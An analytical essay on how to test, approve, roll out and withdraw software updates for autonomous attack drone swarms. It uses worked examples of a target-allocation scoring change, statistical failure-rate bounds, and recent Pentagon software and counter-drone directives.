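In war, updates may come quickly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes target-recognition software that runs on small, cheap onboard chips and that companies can quickly retrain as conditions at the front change. Some of the training data comes from the companies' own battlefield operations. Companies seldom publish when each version went to the front, so the time between updates is hard to establish.

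If a swarm gets new software every two weeks, testers working at the pace of the Air Force thesis described earlier, thirteen flights in two days, could fly 91 missions with each version. Even if none failed, those missions would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 31, and the testers would finish on the day the next version replaced the one they had tested.

Testers therefore have to carry some evidence over. If they halve the weight of all earlier flights after each update, their total never rises above 182. To keep it at the 299 needed for a limit of 1 in 100, they would have to retain about 70 per cent of the old evidence each time. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the update changed.

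### One number in the scoring formula

Suppose the allocation software scores each possible assignment by the target value the drone would destroy on average, minus a penalty for each minute of flight. Commanders complain that targets drive off before the drones arrive, so the developers raise the penalty from 0.1 to 1 point a minute. Two drones bid for a launcher and a truck, and each drone can take one target.

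| Assignment | Value destroyed on average | Minutes of flight | Score, old weight | Score, new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 to launcher | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Drone 1 to truck | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Drone 2 to launcher | 6 | 1 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Drone 2 to truck | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

Both drones prefer the launcher under either weight. With the old weight, drone 1 wins it by 7.6 to 5.9 and drone 2 takes the truck. With the new weight, drone 2 wins it by 5 to 4 and drone 1 takes the truck. Both assignments have changed, although the auction's rules and messages are the same. Directive 3000.09 singles out new operating states and transitions as changes that may require retesting the whole system, but this update adds neither.

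Engineers look for such effects with change-impact analysis, in which they list everything that depends on the changed item and trace each chain of dependencies to its end. The weight affects the bids, which affect where each drone flies and therefore its route, battery use and arrival time. The drone heading for the launcher now arrives in one minute instead of four. If the "launcher" is really a bus, the operator has three fewer minutes to notice and cancel the attack. A trial in which operators took two minutes on average to catch such mistakes would no longer support the approval, and nobody would discover this by reading the allocation code.

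Regression testing means repeating old tests after an update to check that what worked before still works. A test that checks that no drone attacks an unlisted target is easy to repeat. But a test that compares each assignment with a stored answer may fail because the developers meant to change the assignments. If they store the new assignments as the correct answers, the test will pass again without showing that the update was good.

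Replaying the records of the 299 flights through both versions is more useful. If the assignments differ in 19 flights, experts can concentrate on those. Within each one, the replay is reliable only up to the first assignment that differs. After that, the recorded drones flew to places where the new version would not have sent them, so testers have to simulate the rest of the flight.

### Which evidence survives

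Limits enforced in flight are least affected by this update. The proof that no drone will begin an attack outside the approved area still holds if the monitor, its sensors and the aircraft are unchanged. Engineers should check that the new version does not slow down a processor it shares with the monitor. The monitor may also intervene more often, for example if the new routes run along the boundary.

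Each proof about the allocation software needs checking separately. The proof that the drones will agree on who has which target still holds, because it works for any weight when each drone takes only one target. But suppose the engineers had also proved that every listed target gets a drone while any are available. Drones in this auction bid only when their score is above zero. An attack that destroys 3 points on average used to score above zero for any flight shorter than 30 minutes, and the mission lasts only 20. With the new weight, the score reaches zero after three minutes. If the only free drone is four minutes from the truck, it will not bid and the truck gets no drone, so the second proof no longer holds.

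Trial results need more renewal than the other evidence, though some still apply. Measurements of motor failures on the same aircraft should carry over, but trials of how well the swarm divides its targets and how quickly operators catch mistakes have to be repeated. The tracker's flight tests carry over only in part, because its code is unchanged but the drones may now approach vehicles from other directions.

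Retraining the classifier, by contrast, would leave the proofs about the auction intact but require new evidence about the classifier's labels. Change-impact analysis also helps less with a retrained network, because retraining can alter thousands of parameters at once and none of them has a separate purpose to trace.

### The 2026 software instruction

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September, sets out the Pentagon's newest general rules for software. It requires developers to treat software as "never done" and testing as continuous. Research and prototype software is exempt only until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so the instruction would cover a fielded swarm's allocation code.

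The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". It must go through much the same review and security testing as handwritten code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record in an evidence package which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test the software. If the software itself uses AI, they must set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and monitor them in use.

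Suppose a coding assistant suggested the new weight. A reviewer would see 0.1 replaced by 1, which is valid code and does what the commanders asked for. The reviewer would need to see the replayed missions alongside the code to notice the neglected truck or the operator's three lost minutes. Human approval is also required only if the developers regard a scoring weight as safety-critical, which they might not.

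The Department of War also wants officials to accept shared evidence from approved software platforms instead of repeating assessments. This evidence includes security scans and records of how engineers built the software. It can show that the drones received the version the engineers intended, but not that this version divides targets well.

Testers must also accept data from systems in use if it has "sufficient operational fidelity". For a swarm, this could include combat data. The instruction does not replace operational testing. It refers to existing rules for that testing, such as the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024).

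### Faster approval for defences against drones

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September that speeds up approvals much more directly. It covers systems for stopping hostile drones at military bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic sites, not attack swarms (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the Pentagon's summary. Officials must use relevant earlier approvals and test results when deciding comparable cases. If testing indicates a low or manageable risk, they are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. The ten-day target for legal reviews starts when the lawyers receive the information they need. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system,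 configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk".

That last rule would be hard to apply to the new scoring weight, because reviewers could easily disagree about whether the change was material. The two programs differ by one number, but a reviewer who replayed the missions would find that the operator had lost three minutes.

An interceptor swarm that defends a base would probably come under the memorandum, and it might use the same allocation software as an attack swarm. The developer could then offer the interceptor's test results as evidence for the attack version. Those results might be useful for judging the auction, but the attack swarm has a different use, so even the memorandum's rule would not excuse it from a new safety review.

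According to ExecutiveGov, commanders are supposed to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. In practice, the memorandum mainly pressures officials who hesitate. A refusal requires a signed explanation, and if an official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the defence secretary's office. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a revised text of 5 November under which officials record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The revision also removed a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel's help.

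An older memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), covers attack drones and promises investment in one-way attack drones and loitering munitions. It gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm drones, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. A board can meet that deadline by refusing or by asking for more tests, so the deadline alone does not lower the standard of evidence.

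### Competitions as evidence

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September, is the Pentagon's effort to set up its planned command for autonomous warfare. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. In an October open letter quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale" and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

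*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) adds that the project will measure success by how quickly troops receive a scalable solution rather than by paperwork milestones. The Nimrod inquiry supports some of this distrust of paperwork. But people also need a written argument to find out that all 299 flights took place over flat ground. West and Strasiser do promise analytical work with the Joint Staff and the services, and write that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

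Competitions can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose 25 companies each enter a swarm that succeeds in half its missions on average, and each swarm flies ten missions. There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one swarm will succeed in eight or more. An official who saw only the winner's score would probably expect that swarm to do much better in service than it will. Judging the winner only on a fresh set of missions would remove this bias.

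MeriTalk notes that the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. The command's deadline is still October 2027. According to a memorandum of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the legislation sought for the project.

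### What combat can show

Supporters of combat evidence can point out that war provides real opponents and targets with real crews, which a test range lacks. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the Ukrainian army uses small swarms running software from the company Swarmer, and that the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. A unit at war may also collect evidence faster than a test team. At 20 missions a day, it would complete 299 missions in 15 days, compared with 46 days at the pace of the Air Force thesis.

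Delay is also risky. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". He was talking about a new command system, but the argument applies at least as strongly to weapons. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* says the United States has been slow to field drones at scale while its adversaries together produce millions a year. If a swarm could stop an enemy column from reaching friendly troops, some of those troops may die while testers are still evaluating it.

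To judge how much harm a delay would do, an official has to compare the swarm with whatever the troops would use without it. If artillery and individually piloted drones would stop the column almost as well, waiting a month does little harm. If the troops have nothing else, even a swarm with known faults may save lives.

Combat records are much less complete than test records. Suppose a unit sends swarms on 100 missions, receives usable video from 60, and counts 54 successes among those 60. The success rate for the missions with video is 90 per cent, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, depending on how the other 40 went. Those 40 probably went worse than average, because jamming can cut off the video and the drones' messages to each other at the same time.

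Even with complete video, it may be impossible to inspect what the drones hit. An analyst may have to decide from only a few seconds of footage whether a burning vehicle was the one the operator marked. Commanders also choose when to use a swarm, and may save it for clear days and isolated targets.

Companies add further selection by choosing which figures to publish, and some figures, like Shield AI's ten hits in ten, do not measure allocation at all. It can also be unclear how much the software decided. Kyiv Independent reported that hardware limits were holding back autonomous swarms in Ukraine and that full autonomy remained "well out of reach". If a pilot chose the target and the drone, a hit provides evidence about the pilot and the final approach, but little about allocation.

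Frequent updates further reduce the evidence for any one version. If a unit flies 300 missions without a failure using six versions of the software, 50 with each, the latest version's record supports an upper limit of about 1 in 17 on its failure rate. An official who counts all 300 missions is assuming that none of the five updates changed that rate.

The most serious objection is the danger to people near the targets. If a swarm attacks an unlisted object in 1 mission out of 10, a unit that collects evidence from 299 missions will make about 30 such attacks. On a range the drones would hit dummies, but in combat they may hit civilians, who never agreed to take part in a test, or the unit's own soldiers.

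Combat evidence is therefore better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. One well-documented attack on an unlisted vehicle can disprove a claim that such attacks never happen, while 50 videos of successful attacks do little to confirm it. Data from the front can also correct the assumptions behind earlier tests, for example by showing how many messages in a row fail under real jamming. Using combat evidence in these ways makes sense once a swarm has passed enough tests to justify sending it, but the prospect of collecting it is not a reason to send a swarm sooner.

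### Staged release, incident reports and withdrawal

An official can limit the harm from a faulty update by releasing updates in stages. The Army is doing something similar with the command system that Driscoll praised. It tried the system with a division and then in a ten-day exercise with some 10,000 participants, and a corps headquarters is next, according to Terrill. The division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized". That may be acceptable for software that people can watch and correct, but they have much less time to correct a diving drone.

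Suppose ten units each fly ten swarm missions a week, and an update causes a wrong assignment in 1 mission out of 20. If every unit installs it, there will be about five wrong assignments a week, compared with one every two weeks if only one unit installs it first. But that unit will have only a 64 per cent chance of seeing the fault within two weeks, so with fortnightly updates the fault could easily reach the other nine units before anyone noticed. Staged release works only if each stage is long enough to reveal such faults, which means updating less often or first using simulators and silent trials, in which the new version records its choices without controlling any drones.

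All the drones in a swarm also have to be updated together. A drone with the old scoring weight subtracts fewer points for flight time, so it bids too high and wins targets that are closer to drones with the new weight. This fault appears only when the versions are mixed, so testing each version separately would not reveal it. The drones could compare version numbers before take-off and block joint bidding if the numbers differ.

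Later stages depend on honest reports from earlier ones. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft would help if each entry included the software version, the target list and the messages each drone had received. According to Vincent, the September memorandum already has a single task force store technical data and hazard assessments for defences against drones. A task force could do the same for attack swarms. A unit that expects to lose its drones after reporting a mistake has a reason to stay silent, so the people who collect the reports should probably not be the ones who punish the unit.

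The official also needs to decide in advance when to withdraw approval. If the approval allows a wrong assignment in 1 mission out of 100, a swarm that meets this standard still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in its first 100 missions, so withdrawing approval after the first would often remove acceptable software. Waiting for three would remove acceptable software only about 8 per cent of the time and would catch a swarm that fails in 1 mission out of 20 about 88 per cent of the time, but only after three wrong attacks. A reasonable compromise is to suspend use after the first serious incident, investigate, and resume only if engineers find the cause and can show that the swarm still meets its limit.

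Suspending a version is easier if units can return to the previous one, and the software instruction requires developers to address such rollbacks. But the previous version may be the one that labelled caged tanks as trucks, and the enemy may have learned to defeat it in the weeks since it was replaced. For each version approved, the official should record whether the previous one is still safe to use and until when. If it is not, the unit needs another weapon ready before it installs the update.
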